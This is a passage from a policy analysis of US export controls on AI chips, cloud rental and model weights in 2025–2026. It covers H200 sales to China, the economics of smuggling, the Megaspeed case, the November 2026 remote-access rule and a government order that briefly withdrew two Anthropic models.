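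The usual reply is that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells. The Chinese government's conduct in 2026 is good evidence for this. On the day Washington issued its new rule, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing then held back hundreds of thousands of chips that its own companies wanted. An import limit protects Huawei in the same way as an export ban, so Beijing preserved much of that protection by restricting purchases when Washington relaxed its ban.

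Chinese companies' behaviour supports Nvidia's argument better. They ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards, and some pay several times the normal price for better ones. Without government interference, many would presumably buy Nvidia cards and write software for them. But this dependence lasts only as long as the Chinese government tolerates it, so it gives Washington little leverage.

Beijing's division of the market weakens the argument further. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Under that split, Nvidia helps Chinese labs with the work that most affects the capability gap, while Huawei keeps the customers it can serve. Selling inference chips would do more to hold Huawei back, which may be why Beijing has tried to reserve that market for Chinese processors.

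Dependence also requires a reliable supplier. American policy on Nvidia's chips for China changed direction at least four times between 2022 and 2026, and then Nvidia stopped shipping them. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, industry analyst Ma Jihua says that companies that had planned to use H200s for inference now have to change course. He expects that a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips. This view is plausible, although a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing it. A company that has lost its supply of H800s, H20s and H200s in turn would want a Chinese supplier even if Nvidia's chips were better and cheaper.

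H200 sales probably slow Huawei somewhat, but less than Nvidia suggests. Their effect on Chinese labs is more certain, since a lab with 10,000 more H200s can train larger models within months.

### The compute gap with and without H200 exports

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China received no American chips, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 exports could reduce the ratio to as little as 1.2. The first estimate is a range mainly because Blackwell chips are much faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, so the ratio depends on which speed is used. Both estimates exclude chips that data centres already had.

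Neither government has allowed the scenario in the lower estimate, and the table roughly calculates how far actual sales are from it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to at least 22 million H100s, compared with Huawei's 880,000. The table assumes that each H200 sold to China adds one H100's worth of computing there and removes the same amount from the rest of the world. It leaves out other chipmakers, smuggling and rented computing.

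| H200s delivered to China | New supply in China (H100 equivalents) | Ratio of other Nvidia output to Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 25 |
| 200,000, the most Beijing reportedly planned to approve | 1.1 million | 20 |
| 600,000, the reported stock in Hong Kong | 1.5 million | 14 |
| 900,000, the American cap as Introl estimates it | 1.8 million | 12 |
| 9.5 million | 10.4 million | 1.2 |

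China would need about ten times the estimated cap to bring the ratio down to 1.2. Sales at the cap would still halve the gap in new computing power, and they could help a single lab even more. If Beijing gave most of 900,000 H200s to two or three companies, each might have more computing power than any Chinese lab has now. The American rule does not prevent this, because it caps total exports but not how many chips each buyer receives.

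The 50 percent cap is less generous to China than it sounds because it applies to the H200, an older model that makes up a shrinking share of American chip purchases. If a later rule applied the same percentage to the newer Blackwells, Chinese companies could buy up to one for every two that American companies had bought.

### How the price gap pays for smuggling

The price gap determines how many seized shipments a smuggler can afford. Let t be the implied tariff and c the cost of front companies, bribes and detours, as a fraction of the world price. If customs officers seize a fraction q of the shipments, the smuggler breaks even when (1 − q)(1 + t) = 1 + c, or

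q = 1 − (1 + c) / (1 + t).

Suppose the cost of smuggling, c, is 20 percent of a server's legal price. In late 2025, when the implied tariff on a B300 server was about 14 percent, a smuggler would have lost money even if every shipment had arrived. At April 2026's implied tariff of 82 percent, he could lose a third of his shipments and still break even, and at 200 percent he could lose 60 percent. Tighter enforcement reduces the number of chips that get through, but the resulting shortage raises the profit on each one. Enforcement therefore deters smuggling only if the risk of seizure and prison rises faster than the price.

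H200 prices in China have risen far enough to make the trade attractive. Reuters reported an offer of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. If the older price was close to the world price, the implied tariff is about 200 percent. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. It also cites an October university procurement result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about 75 percent more than one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server in late 2025. The comparison is imprecise because a server includes other parts and uses a different version of the chip, but the lower figure is probably nearer to what ordinary buyers pay.

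A legal channel could eliminate most of this trade. If Chinese companies could import unlimited H200s with a 25 percent charge, nobody would pay much more than 125 percent of the world price, and a smuggler with the same costs would lose money if more than 4 percent of his shipments were lost. But the American cap and Beijing's stricter limit made the scheme a quota, so the price kept rising. There is no legal channel for Blackwells.

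Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000, or about 37,000 Blackwells' worth of computing power. That median is consistent with smugglers obtaining about 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which has grown greatly since then. At the same rate in 2026, they would move the equivalent of 276,000 Blackwells, or roughly a million H100s, which is more computing power than China would get from Huawei.

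That projection is weak evidence of what happened, though it does show what is at stake. Nothing suggests that smugglers can expand as quickly as TSMC, and the steep rise in Chinese prices indicates that supply fell well short of demand. Buyers also have less reason to smuggle accelerators if they can legally rent them abroad, at least until the November 2026 restrictions.

### The Megaspeed case

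In November 2026 attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that US officials have investigated since 2024. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

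On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Six are Megaspeed and its affiliates, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. They now need a licence to receive anything under US export jurisdiction, and by default the department will refuse it. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department does not say in the rule that a diversion occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

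*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), by an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes more serious claims based on New York Times reporting. In October 2023 Washington extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singaporean company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet Alibaba committed to becoming its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of accelerators without a licence, which it could do as a Singaporean company.

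This account could involve two different offences. Megaspeed's suppliers needed licences even for machines that never left Malaysia if it was really a Chinese company. If Megaspeed sent machines on to China, that was diversion whoever owned it. Alibaba's remote use of the machines would have been neither offence, since Chinese companies could legally rent accelerators abroad at the time. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relays a report that the Justice Department is criminally investigating suspected transfers to China. McGuire treats the diversion as established, but he also says that investigators have yet to find out how many chips went where. Each billion dollars would have bought about 16,000 B300s at late 2025 prices, so their findings could change estimates of smuggling considerably.

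Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This is a political accusation, not a finding by investigators or a court.

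Whatever the investigation concludes, the case shows two weaknesses in controls on named buyers. First, the government can be slow to list a buyer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government listed it. Even then, McGuire notes, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving accelerators from Nvidia's other customers. Second, the controls can miss a buyer's suppliers. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell accelerators to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

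The bureau has since moved from checking buyers towards checking destinations. A rule of 16 November requires a licence for every shipment of advanced accelerators to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so a new front company in Singapore can no longer buy them without one. Congress may also limit the government's freedom to relax the controls again. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects to pass by the end of 2026, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. As he describes it, the act would leave the Blackwell price gap, and so the profit from smuggling them, in place for at least that long.

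## Cloud: the November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best accelerators could legally rent them in Malaysia and use them remotely. This remote access weakened the chip ban and changed who in China it affected. On 19 November, the United States began requiring licences for most such large rentals.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided over a network. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

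A Chinese company did need a licence to buy advanced accelerators, even for a site abroad, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore could not put its own B300s in a Malaysian data centre without one. But a Malaysian company could buy the same machines and rent all of them to ByteDance.

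Chinese companies used this option heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In early 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had used worldwide a year earlier.

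The US government knew about these rentals, and the bureau could have restricted them by attaching conditions to chip export licences. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that the bureau held back because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, Asia Times reports, would expand the government's powers over remote access. The bill was awaiting final passage when the Commerce Department acted under existing law.

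### What the rule requires

The new rule is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export regulation.

The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* restricts the rental of computing power by controlling the supply of chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced accelerators now needs a licence if they know that a data centre in any foreign country will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on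 the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. The department will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban unless officials refuse most of them.

The requirement also covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it uses them to serve Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export.

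"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the chip rules. Dividing by each chip's TPP gives a limit of

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s, or 12,000,000 / 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s.

That is about 27 servers with eight B300s each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations a second. Chips running at 40 percent of that speed for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 10²⁵ above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A lab just below the limit could therefore train a substantial model, but training would take a year. By the estimate Huxiu cites, a leading American lab has more than 8,000 times as much computing power.

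A lab could also rent 200 B300s at each of many unconnected sites. This would help little with training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would work well for inference, since each server can answer users separately. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's research, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

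The rule's other main requirement is that exporters get a licence to ship advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are due every month, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the remote-access control. For example, suppliers can equip Microsoft's own site in Malaysia without a licence unless they know that the site will rent more than 214 B300s to ByteDance.

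The remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to run TikTok's recommendations.

Shipments already under way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February or "face future export restrictions". This threat may do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

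One large gap remains. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips in those data centres are never exported, so neither requirement applies to them.

### Who bears a chip ban when developers can rent abroad

With the cost shares of the running example, suppose again that the chip ban makes accelerators 50 percent dearer in China. If developers can rent abroad at the world price, Chinese cloud firms cannot charge more than that without losing them. The cloud firm's effective rate of protection is then

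−0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = −0.75, or −75 percent.

The developer pays the same for computing as before and loses nothing. Chinese cloud firms bear the whole cost of the chip ban.

If the leading state also closes foreign rental, the local price of computing can rise. As before, an increase of 30 percent returns the cloud firm's effective rate to zero and lowers the developer's to

−0.6 × 0.3 / 0.4 = −0.45, or −45 percent.

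The table adds two cases. In one, developers can still rent abroad but pay 10 percent extra for lawyers, intermediaries or a less convenient location. In the other, Chinese data centres are so short of machines that their prices rise by more than their costs do.

| Foreign rental | Rise in Chinese computing prices | Cloud firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at the world price | 0% | −75% | 0% |
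| Open at a 10% premium | 10% | −50% | −15% |
| Closed | 30% | 0% | −45% |
| Closed, with a severe shortage | 40% | +25% | −60% |

Foreign rental limits what Chinese cloud firms can charge for computing, much as imports limit domestic prices under an ordinary tariff. Closing it would let those firms charge more, which would help them and hurt Chinese developers. This gives a government that wants to slow Chinese models a reason to close foreign rental, since a chip ban alone can badly damage Chinese cloud firms while barely affecting the best labs.

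But closing rental also gives Huawei more protection. If the cloud firm in the example sells computing at the world price, a 67 percent rise in accelerator prices eliminates its value added. If it can charge 30 percent more, that takes a 117 percent rise, so Huawei can raise its prices further before its customers stop buying. Huawei also gains orders from developers who would otherwise have used Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

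Actual markets are less closely connected than this. Rents for B300 servers in China had already risen by April 2026, when renting abroad was still legal. Some Chinese customers cannot use foreign data centres because they handle sensitive data or need very fast responses. The situation before November was therefore probably closer to the table's second row than to its first. Large companies such as Alibaba both sell computing and develop models, so their gains in one business offset part of their losses in the other.

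Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign capacity makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two thirds of this rental demand is in Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI's compute ratio of five to one for April 2025 left out what Chinese firms rent abroad. If machines in China supplied only 77 percent of the compute those firms used, the ratio was about 3.85 to one. Closing all foreign rental would bring it back to five to one, or to 5.3 to one if American firms took over the rented machines. These estimates are rough because the shares come from different years.

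Counting capacity probably understates the effect on training. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a chip from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100. The rented machines often have much newer chips than the H100, and Chinese labs have used them for their most demanding work.

### Data centres, lenders and American cloud companies

Outside China, Southeast Asian data centres lose the most from the rule. No public register lists their tenants, but Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the estimate is above 45 percent. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure for the four countries would be 63 percent.

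Outside companies own 84 percent of the region's data centres, which they finance mostly with bank loans and lease out. They have less room to absorb a loss than American technology giants, which pay for much of their construction from cash flow. Two operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the ten largest operators' capacity and depend mainly on ByteDance. Both need licences to serve ByteDance, and the exemption for American buyers doesn't apply to them.

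Lenders also bear losses. Groups of banks have lent $48 billion to data centres in the region since 2023, with 31 percent from Southeast Asian banks and 12 percent from Chinese ones. Chinese banks have further exposure through ByteDance. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion towards a single loan to the company, reportedly to finance data centres in the region.

Nanos and colleagues describe an abrupt halt in the supply of AI servers to the four countries in the region that the rule names. Citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, they write that Nvidia asked its manufacturers to stop shipments there. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot fill existing orders, and lenders have paused loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues estimate that at least about $11 billion is at stake in 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of the cloud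 business at risk. It comes from trade statistics, which include servers that went on to China, and it leaves out chips that Malaysian companies bought and rented to Chinese users.

A better measure would be the value of rental contracts. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure combines delays and cancellations, and a data centre that gets its licence by February may recover much of its share. The final total could also be much higher, because operators had only two weeks to react before SemiAnalysis published.

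The rule both hurts and helps American companies. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators in Southeast Asia and are considering selling all four, probably at lower prices than they could have got in October. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google lose any large Chinese customers they served abroad without a licence. But they can still ship accelerators to their own sites in the five countries, while local competitors have to apply for a licence. That requirement also acts as trade protection, because it raises the competitors' costs and lets American companies win customers, including local ones with no connection to China.

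The rule also limits Chinese cloud companies abroad. Cory (2026) told a congressional commission on China that they are aggressively expanding their data centres in emerging markets. They already needed licences to buy advanced accelerators for those sites, and now their landlords and suppliers need a licence to rent them accelerators in large numbers. An Indonesian company that wants Nvidia's best chips will find them more easily at an American provider than at Alibaba's cloud.

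American labs may benefit from lower rents as data centres look for replacements for their Chinese customers. In *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) expects the restrictions to free up capacity for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX has cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30 percent. But Anthropic had returned chips to SpaceX, and other capacity was coming onto the market at the same time, so the rule explains only part of the fall.

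### A ban or supervised rental

The leading state could also allow supervised rental. A Chinese lab would apply for a licence and rent a fixed amount of computing power from an approved data centre, which would measure the lab's use and could cut off its access. The November rule permits this because the bureau decides case by case and can attach conditions.

Cutting off a cloud customer is much easier than recovering a chip that has been sold. Suppose a Chinese lab obtains 1,000 accelerators that last five years. If it buys them, it gets 5,000 accelerator-years that nobody can take back, but if it rents them and loses access after a year, it gets only 1,000. A leader that plans to slow down for safety work can therefore cut off rentals to reduce its rival's computing when the slowdown begins. A leader that has already banned rental has given up this option, and Chinese labs may have found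 other machines by the time it slows down.

But a lab that loses access keeps the weights of every model it has trained, so cutting it off only prevents future training runs. Supervised rental therefore protects a lead only if the licence limits the lab's computing tightly enough from the start to keep it from training a frontier model. A licence could, for example, permit thousands of accelerators for inference while limiting the number that can work together on one training run.

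Rental also gives the leading state information. Gear Live, a technology site, citing the Carnegie Endowment's survey of the debate, says that US agencies can see some of what Chinese firms build on rented American chips, and would lose this view if the firms moved to Chinese chips. The Carnegie Endowment also thinks that Chinese companies have preferred renting in third countries to renting in the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there. Supervision would work best in American data centres, where Chinese labs least want to be. A complete ban on rental in third countries might push some labs into American data centres, as long as renting in the United States remains legal.

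Supervised rental would also do less to help Huawei. If Chinese developers could rent as much as they wanted at a small premium, the second row of the table would apply, and Chinese computing prices could rise by only 10 percent. A strict limit on total rentals would remove this benefit, because developers without a licence would have to pay the higher local price. The leading state must therefore choose between slowing Chinese labs and keeping customers from Huawei, as it must with sales of the H200.

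The Chinese government might refuse to cooperate. It has already limited H200 imports to reduce reliance on Nvidia, and it would have even more reason to distrust computing that the US government can switch off. Garcia Herrero says it faces a choice between independence from American chips and enough computing to keep up with the United States. As long as Chinese chips are much worse, Chinese labs will want to rent, and the government has reason to let them. Supervision would therefore have leverage for perhaps a few years.

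There is a precedent for approving data centres in advance. In October 2024 the bureau extended its "validated end-user" programme to data centres in selected countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An operator that meets strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A similar programme could approve data centres that measure and report what Chinese customers use.

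Supervised rental in the United States or a close ally looks better for preserving a lead than a complete ban or the loosely controlled rentals of the past few years, but only if the bureau sets limits it can enforce. If it cannot tell who is renting or what they run, a ban is safer.

### Identifying customers and what monitoring costs

The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China. Company registers and audited accounts are a starting point, but they may not reveal that a new company in Singapore is renting computing for a Chinese lab, and the Megaspeed case shows how quickly ownership can change on paper. Operators would also need to ask who pays the bills, who guarantees the loans and whose engineers log in. A login from Singapore is weak evidence that the user is there, since someone in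 China can route a connection through a Singapore server.

Checking every small customer this thoroughly would produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 secretly work for Chinese companies. A check that catches 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 19 real cases and 49 innocent customers. Concentrating on customers who rent hundreds of accelerators would reduce the problem, because they are few enough to investigate individually. But the limit applies to the total at a site, so Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Several small customers could exceed the limit together, so an operator cannot ignore them altogether.

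Measuring use intrudes little on privacy, because data centres already record how many accelerators each customer rents and for how long for billing. Finding out what the customer does with them is harder. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load from recommendations and chatbots rises and falls with their users' daily activity. An operator can often distinguish the two by their electricity use and network traffic, without reading any data. It would have more trouble distinguishing the training of a recommender system, which the exemption may cover, from the training of a language model. A customer could also try to hide a training run by making its traffic look irregular, which would slow the run somewhat.

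Reading the customer's code or data would settle most such questions, but few companies would accept it. It could expose trade secrets and the personal information of people who have nothing to do with export controls. It would also undermine intelligence gathering, because Chinese labs that expect American agencies to read their work will do their most important work elsewhere. A workable system would probably have to rely on usage measurements and include a promise not to inspect content, even though this would give the US government a less detailed view of Chinese research.

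Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes how Southeast Asian governments continue to court data-centre investment from both the United States and China. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and a lower standing under US export rules. A government that sees Washington choose which customers a Malaysian data centre may serve could reasonably wonder whether its own companies might lose access next. These governments have few alternatives to Nvidia's chips for now, but the more often the United States uses this power, the more attractive Chinese suppliers will become once they can offer comparable hardware.

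## Model weights and access: the 2025 rule and the 2026 withdrawal order

The November 2026 rule limits the computing power that Chinese labs can use to train new models, but it does not protect the models that American labs have already trained. The US government has twice tried to control those models directly. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the transfer of model weights, which it dropped four months later. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two best models, and the company had to withdraw them everywhere for nearly three weeks.

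### How weights differ from hardware

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a hard drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in less than 40 minutes.

A chip control that stops most shipments is still largely effective, because a smuggler who gets one server into China has to take the same risk again for the next. But anyone who gets one copy of a model's weights into China can make unlimited copies, so a control that stops 99 attempts out of 100 has failed, and the failure is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall weights after their release and that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, both of which apply equally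 to stolen weights.

Hardware such as a lithography machine or an accelerator helps a rival build better models later, while the weights of a frontier model give it the results of research and training that the leader has already done. In the formula for how long a lead lasts, T = L / (r − v), a leak immediately cuts the lead L to almost nothing. It need not change the rival's pace r very much, because the rival still needs accelerators to run the model and has to train the next one itself. If the rival advances at half the leader's normal pace, and the leader doesn't slow down, the leader is six months ahead again after a year. Computing controls therefore still have value after a leak, though the leader can no longer use the lead it lost for any safety work it had planned.

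### Restrictions on weights, access and outputs

A restriction on weights forbids a developer to send them to a foreign company or store them on servers in certain countries. It hardly affects ordinary customers because, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains, they send questions and receive answers over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The restriction does affect the developer's foreign staff, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

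A restriction on access bars people from using the model, whether through an app or an API, the interface that lets other companies' software send it questions. The developer can impose or lift such a restriction within hours, which nobody can do with weights that have already gone abroad.

A restriction on outputs lets customers use the model but forbids them to train competing models on its answers. So far this restriction comes mainly from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both include it in their terms of use, with some exceptions, and enforce it by looking for customers who break it.

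### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as GPT-4 and its contemporaries used, so it applied to the next generation of models. Developers would need a licence to send such weights to any country. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the government would presume approval for 18 allies and denial for everyone else.

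The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia accelerators would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a partner in India.

If the same company published its weights for anyone to download, the control would no longer apply. The White House (2025) stressed that the rule placed no restrictions on open-weight models, and the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could download the open one instead. Each advance in open models would therefore have freed more closed models from control. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the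 exemption gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to develop open models, a field in which China was becoming the leader.

Allies cared more about the rule's limits on chips. The 18 favoured countries could buy unlimited accelerators, while China and other arms-embargoed states could buy none. Most other countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, not counting small orders, and individual companies could qualify for up to 320,000 if they met strict security requirements. This middle group included the NATO members Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s equalled only about 13,000 of Nvidia's forthcoming GB300s. It expected Malaysia to lose the most because of its planned data centres.

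American labs would have lost much less. They could still have sold access to their models around the world, but would have needed a licence or an exemption to keep the weights on foreign servers. None of this was tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that none followed.

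### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5, its best model for general use, or Mythos 5, a related model with stronger hacking abilities that it supplied only to selected organisations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such "is-informed" letters privately to chip companies, usually to stop sales to particular customers in China. This one applied to every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

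The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could give users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had used Mythos and might distil it. If that report is wrong, the order was about misuse and had little to do with preserving a lead. The order is therefore better evidence of how an access ban works than of whether one keeps a rival behind.

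The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The letter treated use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the bureau's long-standing advice on remote access. The rule on rented computing, five months later, avoided this conflict by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. War on the Rocks considers the government's position shaky because the software stays in the United States when a foreigner queries a model on an American server.

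The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had to accept conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

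The order was much harsher for Anthropic than an ordinary export ban. A chip company that loses the Chinese market can still sell at home, but Anthropic could no longer sell its best products in any market. Keeping its older models available limited the damage, but customers who needed something better could go to OpenAI or Google.

Companies and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning, some in the middle of a task. The Diffusion Rule had ranked countries by how far the US government trusted them, but the June order initially applied the same restrictions to a British hospital as to a Chinese military laboratory. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until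 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis afterwards, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models. Losing two models for nineteen days probably led few customers to switch by itself. The larger effect is likely to be on contracts that governments and companies have yet to sign, because buyers now know that they could lose access again.

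### How an access ban protects Chinese developers

In the running example, closing foreign rental lowered the Chinese model developer's effective rate of protection to −45 percent. Suppose the leading state also stops its labs from serving Chinese customers, and the price of model services in China rises by 20 percent. This adds

0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points,

and turns −45 percent into +5 percent. The developer now earns 120 and spends 78, so its value added is 42, slightly more than the 40 it had under free trade. An 18 percent rise would be enough to cancel the cost of the computing restriction exactly.

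| Case | Revenue | Computing cost | Value added | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0% |
| Computing restricted | 100 | 78 | 22 | −45% |
| Computing and access restricted, prices up 20% | 120 | 78 | 42 | +5% |
| Computing and access restricted, prices up 10% | 110 | 78 | 32 | −20% |

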